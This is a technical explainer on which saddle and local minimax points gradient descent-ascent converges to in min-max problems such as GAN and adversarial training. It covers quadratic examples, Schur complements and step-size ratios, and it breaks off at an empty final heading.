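# Which saddle points gradient-based two-player training methods converge to, and why they can miss local minimax points

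## What counts as a solution of a two-player training problem?

In two-player training, two sets of parameters pull a single objective function in opposite directions. One player, the minimizer, adjusts its parameters x to lower f(x, y). The other, the maximizer, adjusts its parameters y to raise the same quantity. One player's gain is the other's loss, which makes the setting a zero-sum game, and researchers write the problem as

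min over x, max over y, of f(x, y).

Ordinary training adjusts one set of parameters to reduce one loss, so a local minimum is the natural target. With two players, the target is harder to define. Several definitions of a solution are in use, and they give different answers even for functions as simple as −x² + xy. A training method may settle at points that are solutions under one definition but not under another.

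The best-known two-player problem is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that learn together to produce realistic samples, for instance images. The generator G turns random noise into samples. The discriminator D looks at a sample and outputs a probability that it is real. In the notation of Jiang and Chen (2022), in *Optimality conditions for nonsmooth nonconvex-nonconcave min-max problems and generative adversarial networks*, x holds the generator's parameters, y holds the discriminator's, and the original objective is

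f(x, y) = E[log D(real sample)] + E[log(1 − D(G(noise)))],

where E denotes an average. The discriminator raises f by giving real samples probabilities near 1 and generated ones probabilities near 0, and the generator lowers f by producing samples that get high probabilities. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, has the generator's minimization in an outer loop and the discriminator's maximization in an inner loop. According to the tutorial, this zero-sum version matters mostly because it lends itself to theoretical analysis.

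Adversarial training has the same form. An image classifier can fail on pictures altered too slightly for people to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed training the classifier against the worst such alterations. Here x holds the classifier's parameters, y is the alteration, which must stay inside an allowed set, and f is the average loss on the altered pictures. They approximate the inner maximization with several gradient steps on the picture and then update the classifier on the result, so their procedure follows the order of the formula. GAN training follows that order less closely, because the two networks are trained together and neither is fully optimized before the other is updated.

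### Why the order of play matters

In "min over x, max over y", the minimizer moves first. The maximizer sees x and picks the best y, so the minimizer chooses the x whose worst case is lowest. In the reversed problem, "max over y, min over x", the maximizer moves first. Moving second is an advantage, so the reversed problem never has a larger value than the original.

The two values agree when f is convex in x and concave in y, meaning it never curves downward along x or upward along y. The minimax theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann in 1928, guarantees this under mild conditions on the domain. Objectives built from neural networks have neither property, and the gap between the two values can then be as large as the function's full range. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020) gives the example f(x, y) = sin(x +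 y). If x moves first, y can always bring x + y to π/2, so the value is 1. If y moves first, x can always bring the sum to −π/2, so the value is −1.

The same function, sin(x + y), has no Nash equilibrium, not even a local one. A Nash equilibrium is a point from which neither player gains by moving alone. Both partial derivatives equal cos(x + y), which must be zero at any equilibrium, so the sine there would be 1 or −1. Where it is 1, the minimizer can lower f by moving slightly in either direction, and where it is −1, the maximizer can raise f the same way.

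Jin and colleagues concluded from this that a good local target has to reflect the order in which the players move. They argued that Nash equilibrium suits games in which both players choose at the same time, whereas GANs and adversarial training are sequential in their standard formulation. A GAN's generator is chosen first, then the discriminator that best tells its output from real data; in adversarial training, the classifier is chosen first, then the noise that best fools it. The argument is convincing for the problem as written but less so for the training procedure, because a GAN's two networks train together and neither really commits first. Partly for that reason, Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, proposed a wider class, local robust points, in which each player guards against the worst nearby move of the other.

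A global minimax point (x, y) solves the sequential problem over the whole domain, meaning that y is a best response to x and x has the lowest worst case. Such a point exists whenever f is continuous and the domain is closed and bounded. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so researchers use local substitutes.

### Stationary, saddle, minimax and maximin points

All the definitions concern a point (x₀, y₀) and small moves around it. The weakest is that of a stationary point, where the gradients of f in x and y are both zero. Gradient methods move along these gradients, so a method that starts exactly at a stationary point stays there. For differentiable f without constraints, every solution defined below is stationary, but many stationary points are not solutions of any kind.

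A local saddle point, or local Nash equilibrium, satisfies

f(x₀, y) ≤ f(x₀, y₀) ≤ f(x, y₀)

for all x near x₀ and all y near y₀. Each inequality freezes one player and tests the other: y₀ is a local maximum with x held fixed, and x₀ is a local minimum with y held fixed.

Jin and colleagues kept the test on y and changed the test on x. For a small radius ε, let

g_ε(x) = the maximum of f(x, y) over all y within distance ε of y₀.

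Let g_ε(x) be the largest value of f(x, y) over all y within distance ε of y₀. The point (x₀, y₀) is a local minimax point if y₀ is a local maximum of f(x₀, y) and x₀ is a local minimum of g_ε for every small enough ε > 0. At such a point, a small change in x may lower f if y stays fixed, provided that a small response by y would cancel the decrease.

Their original wording instead bounds the minimizer's move by δ and the response by h(δ), where h can be any function that goes to zero with δ. They proved the two versions equivalent for continuous f. The freedom in h matters because the maximizer may need to move much farther than the minimizer. Zhang and colleagues later showed that it is enough to check the definition on one sequence of radii shrinking to zero, and that the shape of the ball makes no difference. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained minimax problems*,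 and Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*, work with a narrower class, the calm local minimax points, which requires h(δ) to be proportional to δ.

They also show exactly how the two kinds of point differ. In the definition of a local minimax point, the neighborhood on which x₀ minimizes g_ε may shrink as ε shrinks. If one fixed neighborhood works for all small ε, and f is continuous in y, then the point is a local saddle point. Every local saddle point is also a local minimax point.

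At a local maximin point, y commits first and x responds within a small ball, so x₀ is a local minimum given y₀, and y₀ is a local maximum of the value after x responds. A point that is both local minimax and local maximin is a local saddle point. The function sin(x + y) has points that are one but not the other. Where x + y = π/2, y can cancel any small move by x with an equal and opposite move, which returns the value to 1, so the point is local minimax. Where x + y = −π/2, x can cancel any small move by y in the same way, which returns the value to −1, so the point is local maximin.

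Local minimax points can also fail to exist. Jin and colleagues construct a smooth function on a bounded domain that has none, and they give a condition that rules this out. If, for each x, f is strongly concave in y near its local maxima and all those local maxima are global, then every global minimax point is also a local minimax point.

### The Schur complement and strictness

Second derivatives usually settle which kind of point one has. Write f_xx and f_yy for the Hessians in x and in y, the matrices of second derivatives in each player's own parameters, and f_xy and f_yx for the mixed second derivatives. Near a stationary point, a small move u in x and a small move v in y change f by approximately

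½ uᵀ f_xx u + uᵀ f_xy v + ½ vᵀ f_yy v.

Suppose f_yy is negative definite, meaning that f curves downward in every direction of y. Then the best response to u is v = −(f_yy)^(-1) f_yx u. Its size is at most proportional to that of u, so it fits inside the ball once u is small enough. Substituting it leaves ½ uᵀ S u, with

S = f_xx − f_xy (f_yy)^(-1) f_yx.

The Schur complement S is the curvature in x once y has responded. Jin and colleagues proved that a stationary point is local minimax if f_yy is negative definite and S is positive definite (upward curvature in every direction of x). They call such points strict local minimax points. Conversely, f never curves upward in y at a local minimax point, and if f_yy is negative definite, S has no direction of negative curvature. So when f_yy is invertible, the necessary and sufficient conditions differ only in whether S may have zero curvature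 in some direction.

A strict local saddle point has f_xx positive definite and f_yy negative definite. Because f_yy is negative definite, the subtracted term f_xy (f_yy)^(-1) f_yx is negative semidefinite, so a response by y can only add curvature in x. Every strict local saddle point is therefore a strict local minimax point. The converse is false, because S can be positive while f_xx is negative. A strict local maximin point instead has f_xx positive definite and f_yy − f_yx (f_xx)^(-1) f_xy negative definite.

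When f_yy is singular, meaning that f has no curvature along some direction of y, the inverse in S does not exist, and second derivatives may not determine whether a point is local minimax. Zhang and colleagues note that this may happen in real applications. One of their examples is −x² + xy³, which has the same second derivatives at the origin as −x². The origin is not a solution for −x², because y has no influence and the minimizer can lower the value by moving x. But with the xy³ term, y can move to the edge of its ball on the same side as x, which gives the value ε³|x| − x². This has a local minimum at x = 0, so the origin is a local minimax point. Local minimax points that do not satisfy the strict conditions are called non-strict.

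### The same words in other senses

Papers use these terms differently, so it helps to check each one's definitions first. In ordinary calculus, a saddle point is any stationary point where a function rises in some directions and falls in others, whichever player controls them. Mądry and colleagues call the entire min-max problem a "saddle point problem". The term "local min-max" is more confusing. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, define a local min-max point by the two inequalities of the local saddle point, and say in a footnote that optimization researchers call these points local saddles. Readers who apply Jin and colleagues' definition will misunderstand their theorems.

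Work on computational complexity uses an even looser notion of solution. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, study an "(ε, δ)-local min-max equilibrium" and show that, for small enough δ, finding one is equivalent to finding an approximate fixed point of gradient descent-ascent, in which x steps down the gradient while y steps up. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, also use the term local min-max, but their condition involves only first derivatives and requires that neither player can gain more than a small amount, to first order, by moving within a box. They proved that finding such points is PPAD-hard, which puts it among problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general algorithm. Even approximate stationarity is therefore hard to guarantee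 from an arbitrary start. Which points attract a method that starts nearby is a separate question, and the answer depends mostly on second derivatives.

Jin and colleagues point out that a strict local minimax point is the same thing as the "differential Stackelberg equilibrium" of Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, in which the minimizer is the leader and the maximizer is the follower.

### Scalar quadratic games

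The definitions become concrete when x and y are single numbers and

f(x, y) = ax²/2 + cxy + by²/2.

Here a is the curvature in x, b is the curvature in y, and c measures how strongly the players interact. The origin is always stationary, and it is the only stationary point unless c² = ab. Holding each player fixed in turn shows that the origin is a local saddle point exactly when a ≥ 0 ≥ b, whatever c is.

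For local minimax points, b cannot be positive, and Zhang and colleagues' calculation of the value left after y responds has two cases. If b < 0, the best response is y = −cx/b, and for small x

g_ε(x) = (c² − ab)x² / (−2b),

which has a minimum at zero when c² ≥ ab. If b = 0, f is a straight line in y, the best response lies on the edge of the ball, and

g_ε(x) = ε|cx| + ax²/2.

With c ≠ 0, the term ε|cx| outweighs the quadratic one near zero, so the origin is local minimax even when a is negative. The maximin conditions follow by exchanging the players. Leaving aside the borderline c² = ab, the signs of a, b and c² − ab give a full classification:

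| a | b | c² − ab | The origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | positive | local saddle point, hence also local minimax and local maximin |
| < 0 | ≤ 0 | positive | local minimax, not a saddle point |
| ≥ 0 | > 0 | positive | local maximin, not a saddle point |
| < 0 | > 0 | positive | none of the three |
| < 0 | < 0 | negative | none: f has a peak, and no response by y undoes the minimizer's gain |
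| > 0 | > 0 | negative | none: f has a lowest point, and no response by x undoes the maximizer's gain |

In the borderline case c² = ab, the stationary points form lines, and the Schur complement is zero if b < 0. The function sin(x + y) is an example at every point where it equals 1.

Jiang and Chen work through a case from the second row, −x² + 5xy − y², for which a = b = −2, c = 5 and c² − ab = 21. After y responds with 5x/2, the value is 21x²/4. They also show that the order of play matters at every scale. If both players must stay within distance δ of the origin, the game's value is 0 when x commits first and −δ² when y commits first.

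Four such games cover the cases that matter most for training methods:

| f(x, y) | a, b, c | Value left after the second mover responds | The origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 0, 0, 1 | ε\|x\| (y responds) | non-strict local saddle point |
| −(3/2)x² + 2xy − y²/2 | −3, −1, 2 | x²/2 (y responds) | strict local minimax point, not a saddle point |
| (3/2)x² + 2xy + y²/2 | 3, 1, 2 | −y²/6 (x responds) | strict local maximin point, not a saddle point |
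| −x² + xy | −2, 0, 1 | ε\|x\| − x² (y responds) | non-strict local minimax point, not a saddle point |

In all four cases, c² − ab = 1, so the full Hessian has determinant −1 and the origin is a saddle point in the calculus sense. Only the signs of a and b distinguish the cases.

Consider f(x, y) = −(3/2)x² + 2xy − y²/2, where x is chosen to minimize f and y to maximize it. With y fixed at 0, the function is −(3/2)x², so the minimizer gains by leaving the origin. If y can respond, its best value is 2x, which gives −(3/2)x² + 4x² − 2x² = x²/2, so the minimizer loses by moving. The Schur complement, −3 − 2 · (−1) · 2 = 1, is positive, which confirms this. If y is confined to a ball of radius ε around 0, however, it can reach 2x only while |x| ≤ ε/2, and the value falls below zero once |x| exceeds ε. The neighborhood of x in which the minimizer cannot gain therefore has the same radius as the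 ball and shrinks with it, as it must at a local minimax point that is not a saddle point.

The game −x² + xy also decreases away from the origin when y stays at 0, this time as −x². For any nonzero x, the objective is linear in y with slope x, so y has no interior best response and goes to the edge of the ball on the same side as x. The maximum over y is then ε|x| − x² = |x|(ε − |x|), which is non-negative as long as |x| ≤ ε. The origin is therefore a local minimax point, but a fragile one, because near zero this maximum is V-shaped and flattens as ε shrinks, whereas in the previous game it was the parabola x²/2 for every ε. No Schur complement exists, because b = 0. Hu and Simchi-Levi use a similar game, −x² + 2xy, to show that points with zero curvature in y can still be good solutions.

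Quadratic games are the usual testing ground because any smooth function looks quadratic close to a stationary point, unless its second derivatives vanish. Zhang and colleagues warn that they are unusually well behaved all the same. In a quadratic game, every local minimax point is also a global one, and a global minimax point exists exactly when a local one does. Neither holds in general. Their counterexample is

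f(x, y) = −y⁴/4 + y²/2 − xy.

The global minimax points of f are at x = 0 with y = 1 or y = −1, where f = 1/4. For any other x, the maximizer can reach a higher value. Neither point is stationary, because the derivative in x is −y, so a gradient method that reached one would immediately move away. The only stationary point is the origin, which is not a local minimax point because f curves upward in y there. It is a local maximin point, which is a solution of the game played in the opposite order.

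## When does simultaneous gradient descent converge to a solution?

Simultaneous gradient descent, abbreviated GDA (for gradient descent-ascent), is the simplest method for a two-player problem. The minimizer steps down its gradient while the maximizer steps up its own:

x_new = x − α1 f_x(x, y)

y_new = y + α2 f_y(x, y)

Here f_x and f_y are the gradients in x and y, α1 and α2 are the step sizes, and γ = α2/α1 is their ratio. Both players compute their gradients at the old point, so neither reacts to the other's latest move until the next step.

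A training run practically never starts exactly on a stationary point, so what matters is whether a run that starts nearby ends up there.

### The stability test

Let u and v be the small displacements of x and y from a stationary point. Near that point the gradients are approximately linear in the displacements: f_x ≈ f_xx u + f_xy v and f_y ≈ f_yx u + f_yy v. Substituting these into the update gives

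u_new ≈ u − α1 (f_xx u + f_xy v)

v_new ≈ v + α2 (f_yx u + f_yy v)

So one step of GDA multiplies the displacement by I + H, where I is the identity matrix and H holds the scaled second derivatives of the two players:

```
H  =  [ −α1 f_xx    −α1 f_xy ]
      [  α2 f_yx     α2 f_yy ]
```

An eigenvector of H is a direction that H only rescales, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. Along that direction, each step of GDA multiplies the displacement by 1 + λ, so t steps multiply it by (1 + λ)^t. The displacement shrinks to zero if the modulus of 1 + λ, its distance from zero in the complex plane, is below 1. If λ is complex, the displacement also rotates as it shrinks or grows.

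A stationary point is stable if every eigenvalue passes this test. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2022) cites the standard theorem: if the largest modulus is ρ < 1, the method converges from every starting point close enough to the stationary point, and the error after t steps shrinks roughly like ρ^t. If some modulus exceeds 1, almost every nearby starting point leads away. If the largest modulus is exactly 1, the method may or may not converge. For example, the second derivatives of x⁴ − y⁴ are all zero at the origin, so every λ is 0. GDA converges to the origin, but more slowly than any geometric rate, so the origin does not count as stable in the sense used here.

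The test becomes simpler when the steps are small. If the ratio γ stays fixed, H is α1 times a matrix that does not depend on α1, so each λ equals α1 μ for some fixed number μ. Then

|1 + α1 μ|² = 1 + 2 α1 Re(μ) + α1² |μ|²,

where Re(μ) is the real part of μ. This is below 1 exactly when α1 < −2 Re(μ)/|μ|². If every μ has a negative real part, all sufficiently small steps work. If some μ has a zero or positive real part, no step size works at that ratio, and shrinking the steps only slows the departure. Jin and colleagues state the test in this small-step form. The bound also shows that an eigenvalue with a large imaginary part, meaning strong rotation, forces the steps to be very small.

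This complication does not arise in ordinary training with one player, where H is −α f_xx. This matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real, and small steps converge to exactly those stationary points where the loss curves upward in every direction. With two players, the maximizer's opposite sign makes H asymmetric and allows complex eigenvalues. The GDA update may then not be the gradient of any single function, and, as Jin and colleagues point out, the method can end up in a cycle instead of at a point.

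### Two conditions for the scalar game

For the scalar quadratic game f(x, y) = ax²/2 + cxy + by²/2, H is a two-by-two matrix with diagonal entries −α1 a and α2 b and off-diagonal entries −α1 c and α2 c. Its eigenvalues add up to −α1 a + α2 b, the sum of the diagonal. Their product is the determinant, −α1 α2 ab + α1 α2 c². They are therefore the roots of

λ² + (α1 a − α2 b) λ + α1 α2 (c² − ab) = 0.

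Both roots of such an equation have negative real parts exactly when both coefficients are positive. So the origin is stable for small steps if and only if

c² > ab and a > γb.

In the classification of scalar games, every minimax, maximin or saddle point satisfies c² > ab outside the borderline cases. Unlike that condition, a > γb depends on the step sizes and has no counterpart in the definition of any solution. It compares the players' own curvatures. A positive a pulls x toward the origin and a negative b pulls y toward it, and the condition requires only that the total pull, weighted by the step sizes, be inward. One player can be pushed outward as long as the other is pulled inward more strongly, because the interaction c keeps mixing their displacements.

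When the steps are not small, the condition a > γb tightens to α1 a − α2 b > α1 α2 (c² − ab). The steps must also satisfy 2(α1 a − α2 b) < 4 + α1 α2 (c² − ab), which keeps the method from overshooting.

The two small-step conditions sort the scalar games as follows:

- At a local saddle point with c² > ab, where a ≥ 0 ≥ b, the condition a > γb holds for every ratio unless a and b are both zero.
- At a local minimax point that is not a saddle point, a is negative. GDA then needs b < 0 and γ > a/b, so the maximizer's downward curvature, multiplied by γ, must outweigh the minimizer's.
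- At a local maximin point that is not a saddle point, b is positive, and GDA needs γ < a/b.
- At any other stationary point, one of the two conditions fails whatever the ratio.

In two variables, small-step GDA converges only to points that solve the problem in one order of play or the other, and which of these points it can converge to depends on the step sizes.

Zhang, Poupart and Yu extended part of this to any number of variables. At a local saddle point, no eigenvalue of H has a positive real part. But for any fixed step sizes and any complex number, they found a quadratic game with a local minimax point where that number is an eigenvalue of H. The scalar equation makes this plausible, because being a local minimax point fixes the sign of c² − ab but not the sign of α1 a − α2 b.

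### Three games with equal step sizes

Suppose both players use the same step size α, so γ = 1 and the curvature condition is a > b. The three games below come from the earlier list of examples.

| f(x, y) | The origin | Equation for λ | λ | Modulus of 1 + λ | What GDA does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | local saddle point | λ² + α² = 0 | ±iα | √(1 + α²) | spirals outward |
| −(3/2)x² + 2xy − y²/2 | strict local minimax point | (λ − α)² = 0 | α, twice | 1 + α | moves away |
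| (3/2)x² + 2xy + y²/2 | strict local maximin point | (λ + α)² = 0 | −α, twice | 1 − α, if α < 1 | converges |

In the game xy, neither player's objective is curved in that player's own variable, so nothing pulls the players toward the origin, and their interaction only rotates them around it. Daskalakis and Panageas show that each step of size α multiplies x² + y² by 1 + α². With α = 0.1, one full turn around the origin takes about 63 steps and increases the squared distance by about 87%. With α = 0.01, a turn takes about 628 steps and increases it by about 6.5%. Gradually shrinking the step size does not help, because no step can reduce the distance. The method fails even though xy is convex in x and concave in y, the easy case in which the minimax theorem applies, and its only saddle point is global.

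In the game −(3/2)x² + 2xy − y²/2, the origin is the solution when the minimizer moves first, but GDA moves away from it because the maximizer responds too slowly. The maximizer's best response to x is y = 2x. At that point the minimizer's gradient is −3x + 4x = x, so a descent step moves x toward zero. Suppose instead that y = x, only half of the best response. The minimizer's gradient is then −3x + 2x = −x, so descent moves x away from zero. The maximizer's gradient is 2x − x = x, so ascent moves y away from zero by the same amount. The two stay equal, and both grow by a factor of 1 + α per step. Starting from (0.01, 0.01) with α = 0.1, they pass 1 after 49 steps.

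The third game, (3/2)x² + 2xy + y²/2, has the opposite outcome. With x held at 0, the function is y²/2, so the maximizer would gain by moving y away from 0 in either direction. GDA still converges to the origin for any α below 2. The minimizer has the stronger curvature and reacts quickly. Its best response to y is x = −2y/3, where the maximizer's gradient is −4y/3 + y = −y/3, so ascent moves y back toward zero.

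So GDA can miss a point that solves the problem and converge to one that solves it with the players in reverse order. No common step size can prevent this, because the update does not depend on the order of play. The reversed problem, "max over y, min over x" of f, is the same as "min over y, max over x" of −f. When GDA runs on that version, y descends on −f and x ascends on −f, so y ascends on f and x descends on f, exactly as in the original updates. If GDA with equal steps converged to every strict local minimax point, it would therefore also converge to every strict local maximin point.

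GDA converges to some local minimax points that are not saddle points. Daskalakis and Panageas give the function −x²/8 − y²/2 + (6/10)xy, which has a point that attracts GDA but is not a local saddle point. There a = −1/4, b = −1 and c = 0.6, so a > b and c² − ab = 0.11, and the eigenvalues are −0.2α and −0.55α. The Schur complement is −0.25 + 0.36 = 0.11, so the point is a strict local minimax point in the terms of Jin and colleagues, and GDA converges to a solution of the sequential problem. This example differs from −(3/2)x² + 2xy − y²/2 in that the maximizer's curvature is four times the minimizer's rather than a third of it.

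### A stable point that solves neither problem

With more variables, GDA can also converge to points that are solutions in neither order. To build one, take the maximin game above in the variables x₁ and y₁, and add a second game in separate variables x₂ and y₂:

f = (3/2)x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + y₁²/2 − x₂²/2 + 2x₂y₂ − (3/2)y₂².

The second game has a = −1, b = −3 and c = 2. With equal step sizes, its characteristic equation is again (λ + α)² = 0. The two games do not interact, so the combined game has the eigenvalues of both, and all four equal −α. GDA therefore converges to the origin for any α below 2, as it does in the maximin game alone.

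The origin is not a local minimax point, because f curves upward in y₁ and the maximizer can gain by moving y₁. It is not a local maximin point either, because f curves downward in x₂ and the minimizer can gain by moving x₂. Each game taken alone has a solution at the origin, but the minimizer must respond in the first game and the maximizer must respond in the second, so no single order of play works for both.

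When simultaneous gradient descent converges to a point that is not a solution, the run looks like a successful one. The parameters settle, the gradients go to zero, and nearby starting points all lead to the same place. Checking whether the point is a solution requires second derivatives, or at least some test of whether each player could still improve.

### What Daskalakis and Panageas proved

The theorem of Daskalakis and Panageas covers functions of any number of variables, with the same step size α for both players. They assume that f is twice differentiable and that its gradient changes at a bounded rate, with Lipschitz constant L. For small enough steps they proved a chain of inclusions:

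local saddle points ⊂ stable points of GDA ⊂ stable points of optimistic gradient descent (OGD).

*The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* shows that, under regularity assumptions and with small enough step sizes, the points it calls "local min-max" are stable for simultaneous gradient descent. Points that are stable for simultaneous gradient descent are also stable for optimistic gradient descent (OGD), which corrects the current gradient with the previous one. The first result does not extend to local minimax points. For example, the origin is a local minimax point of f(x, y) = −(3/2)x² + 2xy − y²/2, where x minimizes and y maximizes, but it is unstable under simultaneous gradient descent.

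The first inclusion also requires that no eigenvalue of H at the saddle point has zero real part. Strict local saddle points always satisfy this condition. The game xy does not, and GDA diverges there. The second inclusion holds for step sizes below 1/(2L). Both inclusions are strict, and the extra points where OGD is stable are not all improvements. One example is the origin in x²/2 + y²/2 + 4xy. GDA has purely imaginary eigenvalues at the origin and moves away from it, whereas OGD is stable there, even though the origin is a minimum in y, the maximizer's variable, and a local maximin point.

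Their definition of "stable" is also slightly looser than this report's test, because it allows eigenvalues of modulus 1. A point can therefore be stable in their sense without attracting nearby iterates. The two agree when no eigenvalue has modulus exactly 1.

Their other main result is that, for GDA with α < 1/L, the starting points from which the method converges to an unstable point form a set of measure zero, so a random start has probability zero of ending there. Displacements from an unstable point grow along at least one direction, so a run can converge to the point only along a surface of zero volume that avoids this direction. The step-size bound makes each update locally invertible, so the set of starting points that lead to this surface also has zero volume. For OGD, they also need the full Hessian of f to be invertible everywhere.

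This result rules out unstable limits but does not guarantee convergence. For example, GDA on xy avoids the origin but diverges to infinity. Even when a stable saddle point exists, convergence to it is guaranteed only from nearby starting points. In an experiment with five variables per player, Daskalakis and Panageas placed a strict local saddle point at the origin of a randomly generated polynomial and ran GDA and OGD from 10,000 random starting points. GDA reached the origin from 79.3% of them and OGD from 87%.

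### Any fixed ratio has counterexamples

Jin and colleagues showed that, for strict solutions and in the limit of small steps, every fixed step-size ratio γ has the same defects as equal step sizes.

Strict local saddle points are stable at every ratio. The proof rescales the coordinates so that H splits into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. The symmetric part contains −f_xx and f_yy, which are both negative definite at a strict saddle point. The antisymmetric part contains the mixed derivatives, and its entries across the diagonal have opposite signs. An antisymmetric matrix adds nothing to the real part of any eigenvalue, so the real parts come from the symmetric part and are negative.

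For other points, they constructed a counterexample at each γ. With γ = 100, their functions become quite concrete. The game

−x² + 0.2xy − 0.005y²

has a = −2, b = −0.01 and c = 0.2. Its Schur complement is −2 + 0.04/0.01 = 2, so the origin is a strict local minimax point. But γb = −1, which is greater than a, and GDA moves away even though the maximizer's steps are a hundred times as large as the minimizer's. For this game the ratio would have to exceed 200. A maximizer with weak curvature needs a correspondingly large ratio, and no finite ratio is large enough for all functions.

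A ratio of 100 does not exclude the wrong points either. For f = x² + 0.2xy + 0.005y², the condition a > γb holds because 2 > 1, and GDA converges to a point where f is at a local minimum in the maximizing variable y. Adding −x₂²/2 + 0.2x₂y₂ − 0.01y₂² in separate variables gives a stable point that is neither minimax nor maximin. The results are much better when the ratio grows without limit for a fixed function.

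### Alternating updates

In practice the players often take turns. In alternating GDA, the minimizer moves first and the maximizer computes its gradient at the new x. On the game xy with equal steps, the update is

x_new = x − αy

y_new = y + αx_new

The small change stops the outward spiral. Each step leaves the quantity x² − αxy + y² exactly unchanged. For α below 2, the points where this quantity has a given value form an ellipse, so the players circle the origin forever at a bounded distance without converging.

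*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves both behaviors. It also shows that under alternating updates, the average of all the points visited converges to the origin, with a distance that shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. Under simultaneous updates, even the average diverges. Negative momentum, which subtracts a fraction of the previous step from the current one, can make the last point converge as well. According to *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018), a well-chosen amount of it is enough when the updates alternate.

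Alternation also speeds up convergence near strict saddle points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied functions that curve strictly upward in x and strictly downward in y, with condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature or interaction to the smallest curvature. In their bounds, each simultaneous step near the solution multiplies the error by about 1 − 1/(4κ²), and each alternating step multiplies it by about 1 − 1/(2κ). For κ = 100, reducing the error by a factor of e (about 2.7) under these bounds takes roughly 40,000 simultaneous steps or 200 alternating steps. Simultaneous GDA is slower because the rotation described earlier forces it to take tiny steps.

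In their example 10xy − y², where only the maximizer has curvature, simultaneous GDA converges by the stability test only for step sizes α below 0.02, while alternating GDA converges for steps up to about 0.18.

Alternating the updates has much less effect on which points are stable. In the scalar game, the alternating method needs c² > ab, α1 a − α2 b + α1 α2 ab > 0, and steps below an upper limit. When the steps are small, the last term of the second condition is negligible, and that condition again reduces to a > γb. Alternating GDA with small equal steps therefore moves away from the minimax point of −(3/2)x² + 2xy − y²/2 and converges to the maximin point of (3/2)x² + 2xy + y²/2, as simultaneous GDA does.

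On −(3/2)x² + 2xy − y²/2, alternating GDA with equal step sizes α converges to the minimax point when α is between 2/3 and about 1.09, whereas simultaneous GDA fails at every α. At α = 1, the maximizer's step lands on its best response, y = 2x, and the next step takes both players to the origin. This works because the step size happens to match the maximizer's curvature. A real training problem has many different curvatures, so one step size could not match them in every direction.

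## Does letting the maximizing player learn faster fix the problem?

With equal step sizes, GDA moves away from the minimax point of −(3/2)x² + 2xy − y²/2 because the maximizer responds too slowly. The obvious remedy is to give the maximizer larger steps, which means raising the ratio γ = α2/α1. In this game a = −3 and b = −1, so the condition a > γb becomes γ > 3. Writing each eigenvalue λ as α1 μ, as before, gives

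μ² + (γ − 3)μ + γ = 0.

At γ = 4 the solutions are μ = (−1 ± i√15)/2, with real part −1/2 and squared modulus 4. The bound α1 < −2 Re(μ)/|μ|² then gives α1 < 1/4, and GDA with any such step size converges to the point it previously moved away from.

The maximin game (3/2)x² + 2xy + y²/2 gives the same equation with 3 − γ in place of γ − 3, so its origin attracts GDA below γ = 3 and repels it above. As γ rises past 3, GDA therefore gains the solution of the min-max problem and loses the solution of the reversed problem. Unlike equal step sizes, the ratio can encode which player moves second. The stable point that solved neither problem in the combined four-variable game also becomes unstable above γ = 3, because one half of that game needs γ > 1/3 for stability and the other needs γ < 3.

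The next table follows the minimax game as γ rises, with the maximizer's step fixed at α2 = 1/2.

| γ | μ | Distance from the minimax point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, twice | grows by about 50% per step |
| 3 | ±i√3 | grows by about 4% per step |
| 4 | (−1 ± i√15)/2 | shrinks by a factor of e in about 31 steps |
| 9 | −3, twice | shrinks by a factor of e in 5 or 6 steps |
| 100 | −1.04 and −95.96 | shrinks by a factor of e in about 190 steps |
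| 1000 | −1.004 and −996.0 | shrinks by a factor of e in about 2,000 steps |

### Why the eigenvalues split

In the last two rows, one value of μ settles near −1 while the other grows in proportion to γ. The Schur complement of this game is 1 and b is −1, so the two values are close to −S and γb. The same thing happens with any number of variables, and Jin and colleagues prove it by dividing H by α2 and writing ε for 1/γ:

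```
H/α2  =  [ −ε f_xx    −ε f_xy ]
         [   f_yx       f_yy  ]
```

If ε were zero, the top row would vanish. The eigenvalues would then be those of f_yy, plus a zero for each parameter in x. Eigenvalues change continuously with the matrix, so for small ε they stay close to these values. That fixes the signs of the first group when f_yy is invertible, but says nothing about the signs of those near zero. To find them, Jin and colleagues write such an eigenvalue as εθ. A power of ε then cancels from the equation for the eigenvalues, and as ε goes to zero what remains is

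det(f_yy) · det(θI + S) = 0.

If f_yy is invertible, θ must be minus an eigenvalue of S. So for large γ, the eigenvalues of H fall into two groups:

- fast eigenvalues, close to α2 times the eigenvalues of f_yy
- slow eigenvalues, close to −α1 times the eigenvalues of S

All the eigenvalues have negative real parts when f_yy is negative definite and S is positive definite. These are exactly the conditions for a strict local minimax point.

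When x is displaced by u, a fast maximizer gets close to its best response v before x has moved much further. The minimizer's gradient at that response is f_xx u + f_xy v = Su, so x is in effect doing ordinary gradient descent on the value of f after y responds.

### The theorem for very large ratios

Jin and colleagues' theorem applies in the limit of small steps. At every strict local minimax point, GDA is stable for all sufficiently large γ. Conversely, if GDA is stable at some point for arbitrarily large values of γ, then either the point is a strict local minimax point or f_yy is singular there. The theorem does not settle the singular case.

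If f_yy is invertible but S has a zero eigenvalue at a point, H also has a zero eigenvalue there at every learning-rate ratio. GDA is therefore never geometrically stable at that point, even if the point is local minimax.

Jin and colleagues suggest thinking of the limit as a training run in which γ increases very slowly and without bound. They also note that, for small steps, GDA with ratio γ behaves much like taking γ ascent steps on y for every descent step on x.

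### A finite ratio for each point

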